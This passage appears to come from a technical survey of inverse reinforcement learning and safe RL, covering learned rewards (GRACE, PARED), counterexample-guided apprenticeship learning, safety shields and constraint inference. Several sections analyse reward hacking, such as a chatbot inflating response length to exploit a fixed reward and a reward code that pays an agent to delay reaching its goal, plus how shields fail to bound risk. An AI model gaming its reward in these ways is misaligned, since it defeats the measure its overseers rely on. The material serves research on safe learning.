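| Robot | PPO, true reward | GRACE with GPT-4o | GRACE with Qwen3-Coder | GAIL, 200 trajectories | AIRL, 200 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,212 | 2,143 | 2,106 | 2,056 | 2,028 |
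| Walker | 2,675 | 2,072 | 2,229 | 1,982 | 2,108 |
| Ant | 6,239 | 5,707 | 6,085 | 5,521 | 4,308 |
| Humanoid | 6,455 | 5,809 | 5,921 | 6,521 | 6,512 |

GRACE did worse than both neural methods on the humanoid, which has the most measurements per state. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model reasons poorly about long lists of numbers.

For Android phones, the search used 28 demonstrations of three tasks in the Clock app, with about 800 trajectories from other apps as negative examples. It again reached an accuracy of 1.0. The evidence that agents can learn from the resulting code comes from AndroidWorld, a test environment for phone tasks. It consists of one training curve averaged over the three tasks, with no table of success rates.

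### A reward with eight features

PARED applies IRL to chatbots and keeps the reward small enough to inspect. In Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, each response becomes a list of eight numbers: a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another language model, the proportions of five automatically derived topics, and the length in tokens divided by 2,048. A logistic classifier learns to separate expert responses from the chatbot's own:

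D = σ(**w** · P₂(φ) + b)

where φ is the list of features, P₂ adds their squares and pairwise products, and σ converts the total to a probability. There are 44 weights in all, and the reward is log D. PARED also trains the chatbot by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point, and refits the classifier to its recent responses as it changes.

GPT-5.1 wrote the expert responses, answering each of 2,000 prompts once for an adult and once for a child. Each audience had its own classifier. As a first test, Wiliński and colleagues generated 16 responses per prompt with GPT-OSS-20B and picked the one with the highest reward. Excluding ties, a language model judge preferred it to a random alternative 58.2% of the time. The figure was 62.7% for children and 54.1% for adults, and the adult result is compatible with no benefit.

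This gain is small given how well the classifiers had separated the two sources. A randomly chosen expert response outscored a randomly chosen GPT-OSS-20B response 87.5% of the time. The figure fell to 67.6% when GPT-5.1 wrote both sets of responses, one with the expert instructions and one without. Much of the original separation may therefore reflect which model wrote each response, which doesn't help in choosing between responses from the same model.

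Training with the reward worked better. The next table gives win rates against the original Qwen2.5-3B chatbot, again excluding ties. Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning for language models. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and "direct reward" means maximising the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores.

| Method | Starting from the original chatbot | Starting after fine-tuning |
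|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 79.0% | |
| DPO | 46.9% | 82.0% |
| Direct reward | 72.4% | 73.8% |
| PARED | 72.1% | 85.8% |

PARED thus learned something from the demonstrations that fine-tuning had missed, though its confidence interval after fine-tuning overlaps slightly with DPO's. It lost its advantage over direct reward on a second chatbot, Gemma 3-4B, where it reached 61.8% after fine-tuning, compared with 75.9% for direct reward. On another set of prompts, with Qwen again and demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED won 71.7% of comparisons starting from the original chatbot and 66.6% after fine-tuning, compared with 56.1% for fine-tuning alone. A single language model judged all these comparisons, and its judgments may be biased by style and length.

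The win rate could improve without the chatbot's responses becoming more like the expert's in the eight features. When Qwen started from its fine-tuned version on the main prompts, its win rate improved during training, but the measured distance between the two sets of features rose from 0.0075 to 0.0236.

### Errors that a reader can find

A reader who knows the task can spot a condition missing from a reward. GRACE often wrote code for the two-door task that ignored the order of the doors. In the ball-swapping task, its code sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both balls without checking where they landed. Sapora and colleagues report that a negative example showing the mistake easily fixes such code, but someone must first notice the omission.

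Readers can also spot a wrong sign in a reward written as code. The appendix of the GRACE paper prints a reward for Hopper whose comments describe a bonus when the first measurement, x, is negative. At x = −1, the code adds 2 × min(0, x), which is −2, and a later line subtracts another 0.5, for a total of −2.5. At x = +1, the total is −2. The code therefore scores the negative value slightly lower, the opposite of what the comments describe. The search would not penalize this error as long as the other terms separated expert states from the rest.

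Zhou and Li's printed constraints for DoorKey have a similar problem. The constraint ?2 + ?3 ≤ 0 is meant to keep the penalty for closing the door mild. But whenever the sum is below zero, the program's condition for closing the door sets the penalty to zero from the first closing onwards. The inequality is probably reversed.

These examples show that readers can find errors, but the errors were still present at publication. Another error was caught by testing rather than reading, when the language model saw execution traces and corrected GRACE's early code for BabyAI, which gave purple and yellow the same number. Because the reward was code, the model could fix it by changing one line, and such a targeted change would be hard to make in a neural network. None of the three papers measures how often people find mistakes in a readable reward, or whether inspecting one leads to safer agents.

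Readability also depends on what the names refer to. The Hopper code scores `state[0]` and `state[5]`, which a reader can't interpret without a list of the robot's measurements. PARED's features have clear names, but a neural network with 27 billion parameters calculates the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, so a reader can check the weight on harmlessness but not how the network arrives at the score.

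### What an optimiser does with a readable reward

The best evidence that inspection helps comes from PARED's length feature. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the classifier once and kept it fixed while fine-tuning the chatbot. The chatbot's average response grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, while expert responses averaged 532. By the end, a randomly chosen expert response outscored one from the chatbot only 7.6% of the time. The weights helped to explain why, since length had a weight of 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children, and the weights on squared length were also positive.

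A positive weight on length doesn't by itself show that the reward is wrong, because the expert's responses might really be longer. Length also interacts with other features, and for the child audience it is rewarded most in responses that are already harmless. The product of length and helpfulness has a weight of −4.52, and the product of length and harmlessness has a weight of +4.32. Ignoring topics, an extra unit of length adds about 4.5 to the classifier's total for a 574-token response with a helpfulness score of 0.8 and a harmlessness score of 0.9, but only about 1.0 if the scores are 0.9 and 0.2.

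Even someone who read the weights correctly couldn't use them to predict how much longer the chatbot's responses would become. With the same features and fitting procedure, responses didn't lengthen in this way when training started from the original chatbot. Wiliński and colleagues identified the failure by combining the weights with response lengths and classifier scores from training, so the evidence supports using the weights for diagnosis rather than prevention.

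There are two ways to fix this problem. Refitting the classifier during training kept responses near 648 tokens and raised the win rate from 58.1% to 85.8%. Dropping length from the features, without refitting the classifier, gave a win rate of 83.7%. That figure comes from a separate round of judging, so the difference between the two fixes is uncertain, but both did far better than the original reward.

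GRACE includes a reward for reaching an object that an agent can exploit, but seeing the exploit requires facts about the environment as well as the code. The reward is 100 when the object is directly in front of the agent and 1/(1 + d) otherwise, where d is the distance in cells. An agent next to the object but facing away earns 0.5 per step. BabyAI ends the run on success, and training uses a discount factor of 0.999, so waiting another step reduces the value of the final reward by at most 0.1. The agent therefore does best to face away until its time is almost up. Over 100 steps, this earns about 138 after discounting, compared with 100 for turning to the object at once.

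The code looks correct because rewarding an agent for getting closer is a common way to guide it. A potential-based version would reward the change in distance instead, so standing still would earn almost nothing. The paper doesn't report whether any agent learned to wait, and its success rates would include delayed arrivals.

### A proposal to separate the reward from the policy

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose making the reward a separate product that people can inspect, correct and reuse with different agents. They argue that methods such as GAIL-style IRL tie the reward to the policy trained alongside it, so developers must redo much of the safety work for each new model.

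In this proposal, a model would learn to score how typical each state is of expert behaviour, using only expert data and without running an agent. An adjustable function would convert this score into a reward. Automated attackers would then search for states with misleading rewards, while other programs looked for untested areas. A human expert would review groups of related flaws, and every correction would have to withstand new attacks and pass a set of earlier tests before the expert approved it.

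This is so far only a proposal. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and illustrates the cycle with a toy example, but reports no experimental results. Malomgré and Simoens prefer to use the reward for potential shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged and so can't make an unsafe task reward safe. For such cases they suggest a hard penalty instead.

In the PARED experiments, a fixed reward that included length failed once the chatbot began to optimise it. The problem appeared only in the chatbot's own responses, so an audit limited to expert data could easily have missed it, although the proposed cycle also includes monitoring agents in use. Without length, a fixed reward did almost as well as one that kept adapting, so separating the reward from the policy may work when the reward's features are hard to exploit.

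## Checking safety while learning: counterexample-guided apprenticeship learning

In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) build a safety check into the learning loop. They calculate how often a policy does something dangerous and reject any policy that does so too often. This is more direct than constraining the reward, which doesn't limit how often the resulting policy does something dangerous.

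The first example is an 8 by 8 grid. An agent starts in the upper left corner and has to reach the lower right while avoiding unsafe cells. At each step it can stay or move to an adjacent cell, but 20% of the time it moves at random. The expert follows the optimal policy for a reward that is high at the goal and low in the unsafe areas. Even so, it enters an unsafe cell within 64 steps with probability 24.6%. The learner received 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without touching an unsafe cell. From these, ordinary apprenticeship learning produced a policy that enters an unsafe cell with probability 82.6%.

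### Why safe demonstrations can teach unsafe behaviour

The demonstrations must have been selected for safety, because about a quarter of the expert's runs should be unsafe if each lasts 64 steps. Collecting 10,000 safe runs would then mean making about 13,300 and discarding 3,300. Human experts similarly tend to demonstrate success rather than failure, partly because a failure such as a car crash would do irreversible damage.

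In a record of only safe runs, a cell that the expert avoids because it is dangerous looks the same as one that is merely out of the way, and the cells next to the danger look safer than they are. Suppose a path to a goal takes three steps along the edge of a pond, and at each step a robot slips into the water with probability 0.1. Only 73% of the runs along this path stay dry, but all of the recorded runs do. No policy that uses the path can match that record, because some of its runs will end in the water.

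Still, a policy that enters unsafe cells 82.6% of the time should have different feature expectations from an expert who appears never to enter them. The set-up probably made that difference hard to detect. The grid has only four features, and each varies smoothly with the distance to one of the four cells with the highest or lowest rewards, so an unsafe cell and its safe neighbour have similar features. Zhou and Li also report a tolerance of ε = 10. No feature exceeds 1, so three steps in an unsafe area change each discounted count by at most 3. Even if all four counts changed by that much, the distance between the two policies would be 6, which is within the tolerance, so the learner would accept the match.

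The learned reward was high around the goal and about the same in the unsafe cells as in their surroundings, so the agent had no reason to avoid those cells.

### Checking a policy against a probability bound

Once a policy is fixed, an MDP has no choices left and becomes a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a probability for each move between them. A model checker is a program that takes such a chain and a formal requirement and calculates whether the chain meets it. Zhou and Li write the requirement in Probabilistic Computation Tree Logic (PCTL). For the grid, it is

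P≤p\* [true U≤64 unsafe]

"A U≤k B" means that B becomes true within k steps and that A holds until then. Since "true" always holds, the formula means that the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 64 steps is at most p\*.

For the path along the pond, a model checker can work backwards from the end:

- with one step to go, the probability of falling in is 0.1;
- with two steps to go, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19;
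- with three steps to go, it is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.271.

A policy that takes this path therefore violates a bound of 15%. A counterexample is a set of trajectories that reach an unsafe state and whose total probability exceeds the bound. Here the robot can slip on the first step (probability 0.1), the second (0.09) or the third (0.081). The probabilities of the first two trajectories add up to 0.19, so these two form a counterexample to the 15% bound. It is minimal, meaning that no smaller set of trajectories would be enough. For a bound of 5%, the first trajectory is enough, while a bound of 20% requires all three.

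To find a minimal counterexample, a program collects the most probable unsafe trajectories until their total probability exceeds the bound. If the length of each move is the negative logarithm of its probability, the most probable trajectory is the shortest path through the chain, so standard shortest-path algorithms apply. When the bound is high, the program may have to list very many paths, which can be slow.

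### Turning counterexamples into a reward

Zhou and Li call their algorithm CounterExample Guided Apprenticeship Learning (CEGAL). It takes the same inputs as ordinary apprenticeship learning, plus a PCTL requirement and an initial policy that satisfies it. The algorithm keeps a list of safe policies, which starts with only the initial policy, and a list of counterexamples, which starts empty.

1. Learn a first policy by ordinary apprenticeship learning.
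2. Check the current policy with the model checker.
3. If it is safe and its feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, return it and stop. If it is safe but not close enough, add it to the list of safe policies.
4. If it is unsafe, generate a counterexample, compute its feature expectations as if it were a set of demonstrations, and add it to the list of counterexamples.
5. Find new reward weights **w**, of length at most 1, by solving the optimisation problem below.
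6. Compute the best policy for the new reward and return to step 2.

The weights in step 5 maximise the smallest value of

**w** · [k(μ(expert) − μ(π)) + (1 − k)(μ(π̃) − μ(cex))]

where π and π̃ range over the safe policies and cex over the counterexamples. The first difference is the max-margin objective of Abbeel and Ng, which gives the expert a lead over the policies found so far. The second gives the safe policies a lead over the counterexamples. The number k sets the balance between them, and at k = 1 the problem is ordinary apprenticeship learning.

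The algorithm keeps k between 1 and a lower limit that starts at 0. After an unsafe policy, it lowers k part of the way towards that limit (halfway in the experiments). After a safe policy, it raises the limit to the current k and sets k back to 1 to try for better performance.

| Round | k | Result of the check | Lower limit afterwards | Next k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | unsafe | 0 | 0.5 |
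| 2 | 0.5 | unsafe | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | safe | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | unsafe | 0.25 | 0.625 |

The robot with two routes shows how k changes the reward. Suppose that entering the wet cell is unsafe and the robot can also stay at the start forever. The expert takes the long route, whose feature expectations for the wet cell and the goal are (0, 0.729). The list of safe policies contains only staying at the start, with (0, 0), and the only counterexample is the short route, with (0.9, 0.81).

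| k | Weight on the wet cell | Weight on the goal | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | short route |
| 0.75 | −0.547 | 0.837 | long route |
| 0.5 | −0.996 | −0.090 | stay at the start |

At k = 1, the reward ignores the water, so the robot takes the short route because it reaches the goal sooner. At k = 0.5, the robot does nothing, because the counterexample passes through the goal as well as the water, and moving away from it lowers the reward for both. The useful value is between these two. If the first round of learning returns the short route, CEGAL tries k = 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75 in turn, then stops with the expert's route.

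In 2016, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson proposed an IRL method that learns from failed demonstrations as well as successful ones. Zhou and Li object that it needs many failed demonstrations, which can be very costly to collect. CEGAL calculates its failures from the model, so it doesn't need real ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

If the initial policy π₀ satisfies the requirement, Zhou and Li prove that CEGAL returns a policy π\* that also satisfies it and is at least as close to the expert:

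‖μ(expert) − μ(π\*)‖ ≤ ‖μ(expert) − μ(π₀)‖

The proof follows from the two ways the algorithm can stop. It may find a policy that passes the safety check and lies within ε of the expert. That policy is closer to the expert than π₀, because the algorithm would have returned π₀ immediately if π₀ had been within ε. Otherwise, the algorithm stops when the current policy is unsafe and k has come within a small distance σ of its lower limit. It then returns the policy closest to the expert from its list of policies that passed the check. Since π₀ is on that list, the result can't be further from the expert than π₀.

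This guarantee is strong for safety but weak for performance. If the algorithm never finds a better safe policy, it returns π₀, which in the grid could mean staying in the first cell forever. That may happen because no policy is both safe and close to the expert, but the theorem doesn't rule out that the search missed one. CEGAL considers only deterministic policies that are optimal for some weighted sum of the features. A robot allowed to enter the water 20% of the time might do best by taking the short route on one run in five, but a deterministic policy takes it always or never.

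The algorithm always terminates, although the proof does not rule out a very long run. With σ = 0.00001 and k moving halfway each time, 17 unsafe policies in a row bring k from 1 to within σ of 0. But each safe policy may raise the lower limit by as little as 0.000005, so there could be up to 200,000 increases. In the experiments, Zhou and Li stopped after 50 rounds.

### What safety cost in the experiments

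On the 8 by 8 grid, CEGAL's policy enters an unsafe cell with probability 19.0% under a 20% bound and 4.2% under a 5% bound. Both probabilities are lower than the expert's 24.6%. For the 20% bound, the learned reward was low in the unsafe areas as well as high at the goal. Zhou and Li give no returns for these policies, so the grid results don't show how the extra safety affected performance.

In the cart-pole task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. A state is unsafe if the pole leans at least 20° to one side while the cart is at least 0.3 units from the centre on the same side. The learner had 2,000 demonstrations, all of which kept the pole upright for 200 steps without entering an unsafe state.

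| Cart-pole policy | Probability of a violation | Average steps | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary apprenticeship learning | 49.1% | 165 | 2 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 | |
| CEGAL, bound 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 10 |
| CEGAL, bound 25% | 9.3% | 136 | 14 |
| CEGAL, bound 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 10 |
| CEGAL, bound 15% | 6.9% | 118 | 22 |
| CEGAL, bound 10% | 7.2% | 136 | 22 |
| CEGAL, bound 5% | 0.04% | 83 | 50 |

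In mountain-car, a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb the hill on the right within 66 steps, and fewer steps are better. Zhou and Li added a speed limit near both hilltops. In the 2,000 demonstrations, the car never exceeded this limit and took 40 steps on average.

| Mountain-car policy | Probability of a violation | Average steps | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
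| Ordinary apprenticeship learning | 69.2% | 54 | 50 |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | fails | |
| CEGAL, bound 60% | 43.4% | 57 | 9 |
| CEGAL, bound 50% | 47.2% | 55 | 17 |
| CEGAL, bound 40% | 29.3% | 61 | 26 |
| CEGAL, bound 30% | 18.9% | 64 | 17 |
| CEGAL, bound 20% | 4.9% | fails | 40 |

All the CEGAL policies met their bounds. In cart-pole, policies with bounds from 30% to 10% achieved between 18% and 28% fewer steps than ordinary apprenticeship learning, which Zhou and Li describe as comparable performance. With a bound of 5%, the policy achieved half as many steps as ordinary apprenticeship learning. In mountain-car, the car never reached the top under a bound of 20%.

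Zhou and Li attribute the losses to tighter bounds giving the agent less freedom. The demonstrations suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. In both tasks, the expert did better than any of the learned policies and never broke the rules in 2,000 runs. Unless those runs were also selected for safety from a much larger set, policies that are both safe and good exist, and CEGAL didn't find them. The cart-pole results are another sign of this. The policy for the 10% bound is safer than the one for the 30% bound and keeps the pole up for longer. It also satisfies the 30% bound, but the search under that bound stopped at a worse policy.

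Computing time grows quickly with the number of states. On a 64 by 64 grid, with 4,096 states, each round took just under a minute, most of it spent computing feature expectations and checking the model. *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022) extended the algorithm to two agents, so the model needs a state for every combination of their positions. Two agents on a 16 by 16 grid have 65,536 joint states, and one round took about 1 hour and 46 minutes.

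On an 8 by 8 grid, Zhao's two agents entered unsafe cells with probabilities of 0.92 and 0.87 under ordinary apprenticeship learning. With CEGAL and a bound of 0.25, the probabilities fell to 0.34 and 0.26. Both are still above the bound, though by the theorem any policy the algorithm returns should meet it. Zhao says the figures cover the entire learning process, so they may include earlier, unsafe policies. The two agents moved independently, so the test didn't include collisions or other dangers they could pose to each other.

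### Safe in the model, safe in the world

The guarantee covers only what the requirement states, and a requirement can leave out something obvious. In cart-pole, the safest possible policy lets the pole fall over while the cart stays near the centre. This counts as perfectly safe because the rule only forbids the pole from leaning when the cart is off to one side. Zhou and Li wrote these rules by hand, although other methods can learn such rules from demonstrations.

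A bound also applies only to the stated starting point and number of steps. A policy that meets a 5% bound may enter an unsafe state in 5% of its runs, which would make the probability of at least one violation in ten independent runs about 40%.

The initial safe policy is often easy to find, since an agent can stay where it is. It's harder to find for an aircraft in flight, which can't stop. If no obvious candidate exists, a model checker can compute the safest policy in the model. If that policy doesn't meet the safety requirement, no policy in the model can.

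CEGAL's most demanding requirement is a model with a finite set of states and the probability of every transition. This model was known for the grid. In cart-pole and mountain-car, positions and speeds vary continuously and the learner didn't know the dynamics, so Zhou and Li built a finite model from sampled data. The violation probabilities in the two tables come from that model, while the average steps come from 5,000 runs in the simulator. Zhou and Li don't report how often the policies broke the rules in the simulator. The experiments therefore show that the policies are safe only in the constructed model, not in the environment it approximates.

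The difference can be large even in a simple case. Suppose the true chance of slipping at each step along the pond's edge is 0.1, but a learner observes only one slip in 20 steps and estimates it as 0.05. For a path with three steps along the edge, the estimated risk is 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%, so the policy passes a 15% bound although its true risk is 27%. This mistake would be common, since about 39% of such samples contain one slip or none. Optimisation could make it worse, because a search for policies that pass the check favours those whose risks the model underestimates.

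### Blocking unsafe actions as they arise

CEGAL checks a complete policy before anyone uses it. Shielding instead puts a monitor, called a shield, between the agent and the environment to block or replace dangerous actions one at a time. It works with any policy, including one still being learned. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical shield, which allows an action only if the agent can still avoid every bad state with certainty afterwards. If the agent can do so from its starting state, it never reaches a bad one. Where every action carries some small risk, such a shield may block most of the agent's useful actions.

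Shields that tolerate some risk are harder to design. If a shield checks each action separately against a 10% bound, two successive actions with a risk of 8% each would both pass, even though their combined risk is about 15%. Heck and colleagues point out that the usual probabilistic shields have this weakness and so don't guarantee any bound on the total risk.

They also prove that no shield can both guarantee a probability bound and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a harmless button and a fatal one, and the bound is 50%. A policy that presses the fatal button in only one of the rooms has a risk of exactly 50%, so it is safe. To leave both such policies unchanged, the shield must allow the fatal button in either room. Because each run visits only one room, the shield then also allows a policy that always presses the fatal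 button, which has a risk of 100%. CEGAL avoids this because the model checker adds up the risk over all branches of a known policy.

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this problem by making the agent decide in advance how to allocate its risk. The agent starts with a risk budget equal to the bound. With every action, it must assign a budget to each possible next state, and the average of these can't exceed its current budget. Before the coin toss, the agent could assign a budget of 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, and the shield would then allow the fatal button only in the first. The agent can therefore follow either of the two safe policies, but not their unsafe combination.

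A shield doesn't change the reward the agent has learned. If a designer added one to the policy that ordinary apprenticeship learning produced on the grid, the reward function would still give the unsafe cells values similar to their neighbours', and the agent would keep trying to cross them. CEGAL corrects the reward, which might help on another map, but its safety guarantee covers only the policy and model it checked.

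Another option is to apply the safety rules while learning what the task is. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations to learn an automaton that describes which sequences of events complete a task. For instance, an underwater robot may have to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order while avoiding coral reefs. The algorithm generalises by merging states of the automaton, and it applies the safety rules throughout so that the automaton never accepts an unsafe sequence. A planner then looks for a strategy that completes the task whatever the fish do. This guarantee is stricter than a probability bound, but it requires a discrete model in which each action has one known outcome.

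### Working without a known model

Much recent work on shielding tries to remove the need for a known model. The method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replaces each estimated probability with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence, and assumes the worst case within the intervals. At the pond, one slip in 20 steps gives a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.249. The path's worst-case risk is then 58%, so it fails the 15% bound that it passed with the single estimate. With 200 slips in 2,000 steps, the upper end of the interval falls to about 0.114 and the worst-case risk to 30%, close to the true 27%.

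Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if all the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that the shield allows meets the bound in the real environment. They tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields built from single estimates of the probabilities often missed the required safety level at small to moderate sample sizes, even when the agents earned high rewards. The interval-based shields met the required level, but their agents earned lower rewards when samples were few. With too few samples, the method sometimes couldn't construct a shield. The measured safety levels are rough, since each evaluation used only 15 episodes and the averages cover three random seeds. CEGAL also used models built from single estimates for cart-pole and mountain-car, which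 makes the missing simulator results more important.

CEGAL's verifier could in principle use the same intervals. The learner would still need a finite description of everything relevant to safety, and a simulator in which it can try every action in every state without harm. It would also need to know either which transitions are possible or a lower bound on the probability of any possible transition, because otherwise no number of samples can rule out a transition that hasn't happened.

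Collecting the samples is a safety problem if no simulator is available. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with a known map of the possible transitions, estimates their probabilities as the agent explores, and recomputes the shield as the estimates improve. If the data put the risk of an action between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that could show it to be acceptable. An optimistic shield allows the action, although its true risk may exceed the limit. The shield also looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and ignores the risk the agent has already taken. If it finds no action that is safe enough, it allows those closest to the safest one.

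Other methods do without transition probabilities and rely on something else instead:

| Method | What it uses in place of a known model | What its safety depends on |
|---|---|---|
| *ProSh* | A learned critic that estimates the risk of a backup policy | The critic's accuracy |
| Probabilistic Option Shielding | A learned critic that estimates whether a whole sequence of actions will end safely | The critic's accuracy |
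| Recovery-based shielding | A statistical model of the dynamics, learned during training | A backup controller and a region in which it is known to be safe |

The theory behind *ProSh* (2025) covers only deterministic environments. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) report that their shield makes training on navigation tasks considerably safer than a shield that looks one step ahead, with equal task performance. The backup controller in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) has much the same role as CEGAL's initial safe policy, since the agent falls back on it when nothing better is known to be safe.

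Counterexamples can also be useful without a known model. Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, study an agent that observes its rewards but at first knows nothing about the environment. As it explores, it builds a simplified model of where it has been and which areas were unsafe. When a statistical test indicates that violations are too frequent, exploration stops and the algorithm extracts counterexamples from the simplified model. Each counterexample becomes a small simulator in which the agent practises and is penalised for reaching an unsafe state. The agent then returns to the real environment.

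The next table shows the share of safe episodes during exploration. The standard method is Q-learning on the first two tasks and deep Q-learning on the others.

| Task | Target | Standard method | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 80% | 29.9% | 57.2% |
| Frozen lake | 65% | 33.9% | 44.3% |
| Grid with continuous positions | 80% | 54.8% | 68.7% |
| Mars rover | 80% | 68.1% | 77.5% |

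Ji and Filieri state in their abstract that the method reduced violations by 40.3% on average. According to their table, however, 40.3% is the average relative increase in the share of safe episodes, and violations fell by about 29%. Rewards were slightly higher than with the standard methods on three tasks and lower on the Mars rover task (0.86 compared with 0.947).

The agent's overall safety rate stayed below the target on all four tasks. Ji and Filieri prove that learning eventually converges to a policy that has the highest reward and meets the safety requirement, if one exists, but they don't bound the number of violations before then. With no prior knowledge of the environment, the agent can discover an unsafe state only by entering it.

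## Learning the constraints that an expert obeys

CEGAL and shields both need someone to state what counts as unsafe, but experts often follow safety rules that nobody has written down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging onto a highway, where the acceptable gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) infers such rules from demonstrations.

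### Constrained MDPs and the inverse problem

A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget α to the usual model. The agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those that satisfy

E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) | π] ≤ α

If α = 0, the constraint is hard, and the agent must never incur a cost. A positive α makes the constraint soft, so only the average cost has to stay within the budget.

Suppose the two-route robot earns 1 for reaching the goal and nothing elsewhere, but entering the wet cell has a cost of 1. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its expected cost is 0.9p. With a budget of 0, it must always take the long route. With a budget of 0.18, it can take the short route on one run in five, which raises its return from 0.729 to about 0.745.

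The inverse problem is to find a cost function under which the expert's policy is optimal. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) considers only hard constraints, so the unknown is a set C of forbidden state-action pairs.

Most methods assume that the reward is known and learn only the constraints. If both were unknown, a learner could explain the behavior of the robot's expert either by a ban on the wet cell or by a reward of −0.5 for entering it, so it would never need a ban. Liu and colleagues give this ambiguity as the reason for assuming a known reward. Anwar and colleagues add the practical argument that most goals have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the first half is usually easy to write as a reward.

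Even when the reward is known, an expert's behaviour reveals only the constraints that reduce the reward the expert can earn. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an expert is optimal under the constraint but never takes an action that would earn more reward than their own, that action must violate the constraint. The expert would avoid an action that earns less even if it were allowed, so its absence doesn't show whether the constraint forbids it.

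*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives an algorithm for the first case. It samples trajectories that would have served the expert better than the demonstrated ones, treats them as unsafe, and solves an integer programme for an unsafe region consistent with both groups. Chou and colleagues show that the method can learn a guaranteed subset of the true constraint. If the robot expert is optimal, the short route must contain something forbidden, and this must be the wet cell because the expert visits every other part of the route. If the short route crossed two wet cells, the learner could infer only that at least one of them was forbidden.

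### How likely the demonstrations are under a ban

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank the possible constraints by probability. They use the maximum entropy model for environments where each action has a certain outcome. Under a constraint set C, the probability of a trajectory is

p(τ | C) = exp(βR(τ)) / Z(C) if τ avoids C, and 0 otherwise

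where R(τ) is the return, β measures how consistently the expert pursues it, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(βR(τ)) over all trajectories that avoid C. For N independent demonstrations, the likelihood is

p(demonstrations | C) = Πᵢ exp(βR(τᵢ)) / Z(C)ᴺ

as long as none of them enters C. The reward is known, so the numerator is the same for every such C. The most likely constraint is therefore the one with the smallest Z(C). In other words, it removes the trajectories that an unconstrained expert would have been most likely to follow, without removing any that the real expert did follow.

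For the robot, let β = 1 and suppose we have ten demonstrations of the long route. Without a constraint, the probability of going long is

exp(0.729) / (exp(0.729) + exp(0.81)) ≈ 0.48

and the probability of doing so ten times in a row is about 0.00065. With a ban on the wet cell, the long route is the only one left, so the likelihood is 1. The ban makes the demonstrations about 1,500 times as likely.

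A single demonstration of the short route would reduce the likelihood of the ban to zero. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it, so someone must first remove any demonstrations in which the expert breaks it.

### Banning no more than necessary

If any set of pairs can be forbidden, the likelihood is highest when C contains everything absent from the demonstrations. The learner would then treat every unvisited cell as dangerous. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time and stopping early:

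1. Calculate how likely an expert who obeys only the current constraints would be to enter each state, use each action or encounter each feature.
2. Discard any candidate that occurs in a demonstration.
3. Ban the most likely of the remaining candidates, along with any action that is certain to lead into a forbidden state.
4. Repeat until another ban would barely improve the match between the predicted trajectories and the demonstrated ones.

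The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions measures the match. When all the demonstrations follow the same route, it equals −ln of the probability of that route under the model. In their experiments, Scobee and Sastry stop adding bans when a new one would lower the divergence by 0.1 or less.

The stopping rule depends on how consistent the learner thinks the expert is. Suppose the robot could also take a harmless detour that reaches the goal at t = 6, but all the demonstrations still follow the long route.

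| | β = 1 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the long route with no ban | 34% | 16% |
| With the wet cell banned | 55% | 98% |
| With the detour banned as well | 100% | 100% |
| Fall in divergence from the first ban | 0.47 | 1.78 |
| Fall in divergence from the second ban | 0.60 | 0.02 |

With β = 20, the algorithm stops after banning the wet cell. With β = 1, which assumes a more erratic expert, it predicts that demonstrations will take the detour fairly often. None do, so it bans the detour too. Underestimating the expert's consistency can therefore lead the algorithm to infer constraints that don't exist.

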